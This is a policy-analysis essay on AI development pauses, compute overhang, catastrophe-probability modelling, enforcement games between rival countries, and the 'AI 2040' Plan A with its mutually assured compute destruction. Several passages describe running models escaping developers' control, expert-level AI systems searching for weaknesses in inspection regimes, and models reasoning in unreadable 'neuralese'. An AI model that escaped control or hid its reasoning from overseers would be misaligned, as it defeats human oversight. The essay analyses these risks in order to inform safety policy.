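The company pauses of 2026 were too short to show how fast developers would catch up after a long ceiling. Very fast catch-up could raise the danger, as people who worry about overhang assume, because there would be little time at each level of capability to notice and correct mistakes. It could also lower the danger if a powerful AI system is dangerous for as long as it runs, because developers would spend fewer months at each dangerous level. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from.

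### How monthly dangers add up

Gan uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model at a given level of capability. A model that is already running might escape its developers' control this month or next month, so this danger adds up over time. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, and it comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. During a one-year pause, the world faces twelve months of state hazard and no step hazard.

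The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of 11%. At 0.1 a month, the cumulative hazard is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the formula converts this to a probability of 70%.

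The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that a government might limit each company to a 1% existential risk per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe 42%. A monthly limit that seems strict can therefore allow a large risk over a year or two.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe in the 18 months after the Automated Coder is 75% if nobody pauses. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. Because better AI systems speed up research, the developer crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months. Over the 18 months, the hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month.

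Waiting therefore adds little danger at the start but is extremely dangerous near the end. If the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and safety research achieves nothing, the first model's state hazard of 0.00235 a month adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard.

Because compute quadruples during the pause, the developer resumes at twice its original speed. This advantage shrinks as the developer catches up, and by the final level research is only about 35% faster than it would have been at that level without the pause. Spending less time at every level reduces state hazard by 0.201. Total hazard falls by less, from 1.386 to 1.213, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, from 75% to about 70%.

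Gan's formula gives the following results for 12-month pauses that begin at different times.

| Pause begins | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Month 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| Month 12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 74% |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

The benefit hardly depends on when the pause begins, but the downside of waiting rises steeply and exceeds the benefit for pauses that begin after 12.8 months.

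In this scenario, the early pause helps only because of the overhang. If compute did not grow during the pause, the developer would resume at its old speed, and the probability would rise slightly, to 75.7%. Gan's compute also grows faster than the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI reports for AI chip sales. With slower growth, the early pause would help less.

### What the numbers rest on

These inputs are judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. Gan states that the scenario's magnitudes are not estimates.

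Some of the inputs are Gan's own, including the equal split between state and step hazard. The same early pause would lower the probability to about 65% if all the danger were state hazard, and would make no difference if it were all step hazard.

The size of the effect also depends on the starting probability. Gan cites the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the scenario started from 25%, the early pause would lower the probability by less than three points. When Gan assumes a 36-month takeoff instead, the early pause lowers the probability by 2.3 points rather than 4.7, and pauses help if they begin before month 30.

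An early pause therefore helps slightly under a fairly wide range of inputs. All of these cases assume that moving faster doesn't make a given step more dangerous, and they leave out the main reason for pausing, which is to learn something.

### Catching up leaves less time to learn

To account for learning, Gan needs to know how much danger a month of safety research removes. Nobody has measured this either, so Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's guess that good limits on risk could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause with compute held constant, and calculates from this that a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger.

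If the developer moves its capabilities research compute to safety during the pause, safety research has 11 times as much compute but, because of diminishing returns, advances only about 2.2 times as fast.

After the pause, the developer can use its extra compute to move faster or it can repeat its original path. Research speed depends on the amount of compute used, which is the developer's total compute multiplied by the share it spends on capabilities. If x₀ is the original share and compute grows at rate G, a developer that starts τ months late needs only the share

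x₀ · e^(−Gτ)

to have the same amount. After a year, that is an eighth instead of a half.

Gan's equations make it possible to compare the two choices after a 12-month pause at the start.

| | Safety research achieves nothing | Safety research works as well as Gan assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| Pause, then the original pace | 76% | 15% |
| Pause, then the faster pace | 70% | 20% |

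If safety research achieves nothing, the faster pace is safer because it leaves less time for something to go wrong. If safety research works, the faster pace is more dangerous because the developer has only about 11 months, instead of 18, to keep learning as capabilities rise. The overhang can therefore do harm even if speed makes no single step more dangerous. In the right-hand column, however, a pause followed by rapid catch-up is still far safer than no pause, and on these assumptions the overhang cancels a small part of what the pause gained.

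The spare chips could also reduce the danger. In one of Gan's policies, the developer spends all its compute on safety research for a year, then repeats its original path with an eighth of its compute and spends the rest on safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months, which no company would accept voluntarily. A milder version begins with seven and a half months of safety research and then gives customers about 39% of compute. The probability of catastrophe is then 8%. Customers lose about 4% of the service's value over five years, but about half of its value over the first two.

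Both policies use the chips that would otherwise form an overhang, but they work only if somebody keeps enforcing the shares after the pause. If the rule ends completely, the developer can choose the faster pace.

The best time for such a pause is the very beginning, unless early lessons lose much of their value as AI improves. If half of what people learn from the first model no longer helps by the end, and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time is just after month nine. Even then, pausing at the start lowers the probability by 44.8 points, compared with 47.9 for the later pause, so starting too early gives up little of the benefit. Starting too late gives up more because the danger of waiting rises so steeply.

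### Rules that slow every stage

The AI Futures Project's compute shares and its rule that only older models may do AI research slow development without stopping it. To compare them with pauses, Gan adjusts each one so that it delays no level of capability by more than a year. For the rule on older models, this means a lag of 21 months instead of the nine the Project suggested. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, for three levels of productivity in safety research.

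| Rule | No effect | A quarter of Gan's assumed value | Gan's assumed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | +5.4 | −15.3 | −58.6 |
| AI research only with models 21 months old | +16.8 | +12.1 | −6.8 |
| Pause, with the freed compute used for safety | −4.9 | −20.8 | −54.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −3.6 | −6.4 | −12.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research, whatever happens to the pace. A pause in which the developer uses all its chips to serve customers gains the same year as one in which it studies safety, but lowers the probability by less than a quarter as much. The compute shares do slightly better than the safety pause if research is as productive as Gan assumes, and slightly worse if it is much less productive.

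The rule on older models does badly here because it adds most of its time near the end, when each month is most dangerous, and doesn't move any compute to safety. The AI Futures Project still prefers to slow the later stages. In Gan's model, late slowing can help if safety research becomes more productive as the developer gains capability or compute, or if the danger continues after the takeoff. In the most favourable case Gan tries, where safety research benefits from the growth of compute, the rule lowers the probability by 36 points. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safety research would benefit from stronger AI systems.

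A limit on monthly risk can also fail by prolonging the danger. Gan considers a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, staying under the cap slows the companies so much that development takes 52 months longer. The monthly danger is low, but it lasts so long that the probability of catastrophe rises to 95%.

### If speed makes each step more dangerous

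Gan's results depend on step hazard being proportional to speed. Suppose capability rises at speed v and the step hazard per month is k · v^ζ, where k is a constant and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to speed. One unit of progress takes 1/v months, so its total danger is

k · v^ζ · (1/v) = k · v^(ζ − 1)

Doubling the speed halves the number of months needed for a given amount of progress. If ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, it also doubles the danger per month, so the total danger of that progress stays the same. If ζ is 2, the danger per month quadruples, so the total danger doubles.

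People who worry about overhang believe, in effect, that ζ is greater than 1. Developers who train a new model every year can study each one before starting the next. If they train one every month, some faults they would have found in the first model will still be there in the fifth. If ζ were 1, a developer that paused for a year and then made the whole climb overnight would face no state hazard on the way up and the same step hazard as ever. The probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall to about 51%. People who fear a sudden jump would reject that assumption, because it would make a jump the safest way to end a pause.

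Gan acknowledges the problem and says that the overhang worry is precisely about a higher exponent. Suppose step hazard rises with the square of speed and the danger at full speed is unchanged. The faster pace after the early pause then adds about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.17 by which the pause had lowered total hazard, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78%. In this scenario, the pause does harm if the exponent ζ is above about 1.6, assuming again that safety research achieves nothing.

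### The safest speed

Gan takes this way of accounting for risk from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which applies it to all technology over centuries. The paper's "state risk" and "transition risk" correspond to state and step hazard. If danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress can't raise the total danger, because civilisation passes through each dangerous level sooner. In one example, a leap ten years ahead raises civilisation's chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%.

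For transition risk, they reach the rule above, under which acceleration lowers the total danger if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is 1, and raises the danger if ζ is above 1. They don't estimate ζ, but they note that it is implicitly 1 in two models of risky technology by the economist Charles Jones.

When both kinds of danger are present, going too slowly can be as bad as going too fast. If ζ is 2 and the state hazard is h per month, the total danger of one unit of progress is

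h/v + k · v

The first term falls with speed and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at v = √(h/k). More generally, according to a passage from a later version of the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest rate of growth may be finite, but it is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. The abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that the safest rate "may easily be high".

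A regulator can't use this formula to decide how fast AI should advance unless somebody measures h and k. In Gan's scenario with ζ at 2, full speed is safest only because Gan set the state and step hazards equal at full speed. If the step hazard were four times the state hazard at full speed, the safest speed would be half as fast.

The formula shows why a pause followed by a rush could be worse than steady progress when ζ is above 1. Suppose a developer has two years to gain two units of capability, and ζ is 2. If it gains one unit a year, the step hazard is 2k. If it waits a year and gains both units in the next, the step hazard is 4k. This difference is the strongest reason to prefer a rate limit to a ceiling of the same length, and it would hold even if nobody learned anything from the intermediate systems.

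### Whether society would respond in time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider what happens if society spends more on safety when danger rises. They imagine a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up and who adjusts that choice at once. When the planner is already making some sacrifice, a brief acceleration raises the total danger only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces danger, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the values in the paper's main illustration, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. Going faster would then still be safer even if danger rose with the square of speed.

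The threshold rises because one safety measure can cover several risks at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against ten risky biological experiments as effectively as against one. If all ten take place in the same year, society pays for only one year of monitoring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their equation exaggerates this effect, since other precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory.

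Their higher threshold is a poor guide to what happens when a ceiling is lifted, because it applies only if the policy response is immediate and close to ideal. A developer with a large overhang could pass through several levels of capability before a legislature met. If safety policy stays the same during the jump, the threshold goes back to 1. A government could prepare its response while the ceiling held, but it would be preparing for systems that nobody had yet seen.

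Their case for acceleration also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In their example, the danger at time t is the level of risky technology multiplied by a vulnerability that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast the risky technology advances. If the technology grows as (1 + t)^k, civilisation can survive when k is below 1, but catastrophe is certain when k is above 1. Slowing the risky technology helps in this case because defences improve in the meantime.

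A ceiling on AI alone is closer to this example than to a slowdown of all technology. While it held, companies could repair insecure software and governments could prepare for engineered diseases. These defences would remain even if developers caught up quickly afterwards. But people would not yet have the defences that they could design only after seeing what stronger AI systems do.

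## How ceilings end, and proposals to limit what accumulates

Whether anyone can respond in time to a jump in capability depends partly on how the ceiling ends. Governments may lift it on a date they choose. The agreement behind it may collapse, so nobody enforces the ceiling any more. Or one government or company may secretly exceed it while everyone else still obeys. The stock of unused chips and methods could be the same in all three cases, but different people would use it, and at different speeds.

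### A lifting, a collapse and a secret breach

The three-year ceiling in the earlier example left an overhang of 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,400. When the lifting is planned, regulators are still operating and can let developers use the overhang in steps, and delay the next step if one goes badly.

After a collapse, every developer has the same chips and methods but no schedule to follow. A company that wants to spend six months testing a new model has to assume that its rivals won't. Developers can also train openly and rent one another's data centres, so a collapse could release more of the overhang at once than either of the other endings.

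A secret breach may be smaller at first, because a cheat can use only the chips it can hide or misuse unnoticed. With 1% of the leading legal developer's computing power, a cheat could exceed the ceiling about 34-fold in effective compute, instead of the 3,400-fold possible with all of it. But everyone else would still be under the ceiling, so the cheat would gain a lead over the whole world. Once others found out, they would probably abandon the ceiling too, causing it to collapse.

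A gradual ramp helps only with a planned lifting, because the ramp is itself a rule, and the other two endings happen when people stop obeying the rules. Even in a planned lifting, it shrinks the overhang only if it allows progress faster than the trend pace. A known end date gives some protection against a breach, because anyone who cheats shortly before that date has little time to build a lead before rivals may legally resume. For most of the time the ceiling is in force, though, protection has to come from keeping the stock of unused chips and methods small, or from making a breach unattractive.

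### Why a pause gets harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long two rival countries could maintain a pause if each suspected the other of cheating. The leader is six months ahead when both stop making their AI systems more capable. If the follower secretly resumes, 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that have spread from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. As it closes the gap, it has less to copy and slows down, so it takes 12 months instead of six to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

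If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. During a pause, G stays the same because neither country is supposed to advance. But chips keep accumulating and, in Gan's scenario, double research speed every year, so a cheat that starts later has a higher a and catches up sooner. After a year the catch-up time is 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7.

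An inspection system can therefore become too slow even if it detects breaches as quickly as before. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breach, they will have two months to spare when a follower cheats on the first day of the pause, but they will be too late if it starts a year in.

### What each country stands to gain

Gan gives each outcome a value to find out when cooperation breaks down. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. Two countries that both pause, or both develop AI, share control equally, but a country that cheats successfully gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and successful cheating is worth 0.8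 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

| Value to a country that | If the rival pauses | If the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gets a higher payoff from advancing, whatever its rival does. Without inspections, the two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

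Inspections change the calculation because a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own development, which leaves both countries with 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the breach isn't discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. On average, cheating is no better than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32%.

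If both countries pause instead of racing, each gains 1.5, so neither will give up more than that for inspections. Given how much Gan assumes inspections take from that gain, this limit allows enough inspection only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Value of the pause after that cost |
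|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

### What makes the pause last longer

Halving the cost of inspections lets cooperation continue to month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts only to month 10.9.

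The agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the probability of catastrophe during and after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the assumed 10% risk makes cooperation slightly more valuable and cheating slightly less tempting, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

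Slower chip growth would also help. By the same equations, cooperation would last roughly 26 months if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales have. Keeping methods secret also gains time. Halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower adds 2.9 months to its initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months.

These dates depend on the chosen values, and *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that no evidence guides the values it puts on survival and control. The game also treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive victory. In the underlying model, however, the leader still reaches the final capability level first if it restarts on schedule, so cheating helps a country only if it can exploit a temporary lead. And 32% is a low bar for safety, because a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three, even though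 cheating would leave it worse off on average.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In the example it is believable, because a country whose rival has cheated gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. But if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's more dangerous scenario, the leader would rather let the rival cheat than race. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. People who think a race would be extremely dangerous have the strongest reason to want a pause, but they may find it hardest to threaten a race in response to cheating.

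### Plan A

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would keep a ceiling in place for much longer than Gan's three years. *AI 2040* presents the plan through a detailed story in which it succeeds "only in the nick of time". The project offers the story as a recommendation, not as its best guess about what will happen.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop training new models while existing models continue to serve customers. By 2030, most countries have joined a consortium that manages further development. AI systems then slowly become more capable, up to the level of top human experts. A second ceiling holds them at that level from 2035 to 2039 while researchers learn to train reliably honest AI systems and to verify their honesty. The consortium relaxes the limits from 2040, and AI systems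 help to test their successors on the way to superintelligence.

The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* lists three steps towards this. The countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put all of them in secure data centres that both sides can audit. Controlling new chips is the easier part, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them.

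All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what developers are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. This makes it harder for one company to get far ahead in secret, but it also removes the gap that gives the leader time to respond in Gan's model. When two countries are equally advanced, one that cheats takes the lead as soon as it resumes development. If even a small lead is decisive, no amount of inspection will deter cheating.

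Suppose instead that a cheating country would need a lead equal to 12 months of development at full speed. With Gan's fast chip growth, equally matched countries would cooperate only until month 12.4. In Plan A, the stock of chips grows much more slowly after 2034, by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At a growth rate of 0.2, Gan's formula gives about 31 months of cooperation, roughly half of the five-year ceiling that begins in 2035. If a cheating country needed an 18-month lead, cooperation would last about 56 months, nearly the full five years.

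Those figures assume a takeoff takes many months, not the week that Forethought fears. In Gan's game, inspections would have to cost about one-thirtieth of the assumed amount to deter a cheat that needs only a week. A threat to restart development would also achieve little against a rival that had already finished.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would let the United States and China each destroy the other's computing power. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", and Forethought says it is central to the plan because a takeoff could be fast if the deal broke down. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States.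 A country that discovered a breach would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

This could deter a breach even when chips are plentiful, but Forethought sees three difficulties.

The first difficulty is noticing a breach soon enough. If a takeoff lasts only days, inspections that take several days may be too slow. A cheat could copy its new models and methods to another location before losing its data centres, and then have a head start when everyone rebuilt. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspection system. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but people who improve the inspections have to look for the same weaknesses.

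A country that notices a breach still has to act quickly, because the cheating country could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and sent troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the places that host its chips. Adding more countries makes enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

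Forethought worries most that a government might not carry out the threat. With nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim of a breach from responding, since destroying the cheat's data centres would lead to the loss of its own. The victim would be choosing between a certain economic disaster and a race it might still win.

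China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In Plan A, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Both countries also have some stored chips that the threat doesn't cover, but China has only a tenth as many of these as the United States. Destroying everything else would therefore leave China much further behind.

Destroying data centres might not be enough either. A side that cheated could replace them if it kept its chip factories, and could rebuild the factories if it kept its robots. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in zones that the rival can also destroy. In the plan's scenario, AI does about 85% of human work by the mid-2030s, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Forethought thinks governments probably wouldn't carry it out. One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems decide when to strike, without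 human approval, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy before anyone checked whether it was real.

These objections are serious because the threat has to work every time for a decade or more. But a government that cheats can't know that its rival will hesitate, and it might lose nearly everything if the rival doesn't. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of merely returning to a race is enough to deter cheating, so a much smaller chance of losing most of the economy could be enough. The threat is weakest against a government that expects the deal to collapse soon anyway, because that government has less to lose by breaking it first.

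### Who decides, and who agrees

The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but calls Plan A half a deal, because the plan explains at length how governments would see each other's chips and threaten each other's data centres, but not how they would make decisions together. Somebody has to decide which methods are too dangerous to use, whether a strange reading from a data centre counts as a breach, and whether alignment research has succeeded well enough to restart in 2040. Each of those decisions affects how the ceiling ends. If governments can't agree on the last one, the ceiling could collapse instead of being lifted as planned.

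In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan assumes away political conflict. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and influence over the chip industry. They would bargain over security guarantees and access to technology, and so would the countries hosting the data centres. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places on a map. He also doubts that making data centres easy to destroy will make the world more stable. In a crisis, for example, a government that expected an attack might try to strike first.

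The AI Futures Project expected criticism of this kind. It says that most AI policy proposals look worse once someone writes a plausible, detailed story in which they succeed, and that it applied this test to its own plan first. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that the authors still had "tons of uncertainty" and listed research others could do on whether the plan is feasible or desirable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

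Starting domestically avoids having to persuade Mongolia or settle the whole agreement at once. But it would gain only about a year by the project's own estimate, and it doesn't supply the decision procedures that the later international deal lacks.

### Stopping the growth of chips instead

Plan A holds back software and lets capability rise through more chips. Forethought suggests that governments start with the reverse, banning anyone from building new chips and chip factories and letting AI systems improve slowly through better software. Developers would use the permitted methods as they arrived, and the stock of chips would stay roughly constant.

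If such a deal collapsed, developers would have only the chips they already had. New chip factories would take years to build, so governments might have time to negotiate again before computing power grew much. A software takeoff could still happen on existing chips, but it would be slower than under Plan A.

The drawback is that progress through software may be more dangerous than progress through chips. With plenty of chips, developers can run huge models that reason in words people can read. To get the same ability from fewer chips, they may need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read. Better software can also leak to secret projects, whereas thousands of chips are hard to steal. Forethought thinks developers could reduce this risk by preferring methods that work only at large scale, or by designing software that runs badly on any chips but their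 own.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it prefers to allow software improvements first because that choice is easier to reverse. If unreadable models prove too hard to trust, governments can allow more chips, although building them will take a while. If governments instead allow a hundredfold increase in chips and then can't police it, they would have to persuade companies to destroy extremely valuable hardware. The argument is good as long as nobody knows whether compute destruction would work. It is weaker if the early software improvements are the dangerous ones, because nobody can take back a method once it has spread.

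Plan A would also strengthen China. Forethought points out that China has far fewer chips than the United States today and lags in finding new methods, but that it would nearly catch up in both under Plan A. If the deal failed, China would be much better placed to win a race than if there had been no deal. Carrying out the destruction would restore the American advantage in chips, but China would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology. Freezing chips early would preserve more of the current balance, which is one reason China might refuse.

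### Restricting research as well as training

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published the full text of a draft international agreement that would restrict both training compute and research that leads towards superintelligence. The restrictions would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. Plan A lets researchers publish new methods but forbids companies to use the dangerous ones, whereas MIRI's draft is meant to keep people from finding dangerous methods.

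A research ban limits the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which is the stock that is hardest to destroy. Governments can count chips, shut them down or bomb them, but they can't make people forget a published method. Some critics of Plan A fear that researchers will discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then no longer help, and if the method were public, anyone with such hardware could use it.

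Secrecy has problems too. If only American and Chinese officials knew about such a discovery, each government could use it without telling the other. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge how dangerous current research was. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing the ban, because a good idea may take as little equipment to develop as the transformer did. The draft's limit on training compute would help by making such ideas harder to prove at full scale.

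MIRI's draft acknowledges that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might reveal sensitive information, and the agreement could make some kinds of authoritarian rule easier. The draft argues that these harms are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be worse. Plan A gives up much less. In its scenario, the economy doubles every year by 2035 and the US government pays each citizen an annual dividend of about a million dollars, so governments might find it easier to keep voters' support.

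*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a complete and permanent pause on the grounds that it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades. The race would then resume, perhaps between countries on worse terms with each other, and secret projects would have had longer to make progress. MIRI's draft would face the same risk of collapse if safe development took a long time. How bad the collapse would be depends on what had accumulated by then.

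If MIRI's ban worked for three years and then collapsed, few new methods would be waiting, and many researchers would have moved to other work. Companies could still have bought chips to serve customers, unless governments also limited production. On the spending paths considered earlier, those purchases would add between 0.3 and 1.2 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with about two by 2033 on the faster chip growth that Plan A forecasts. Anyone who broke Plan A would also have several years of banned methods to apply. But researchers under Plan A would have spent those years studying AI systems close to the level of top human experts, while under MIRI's ban they could have studied nothing stronger than the systems that existed when it began.
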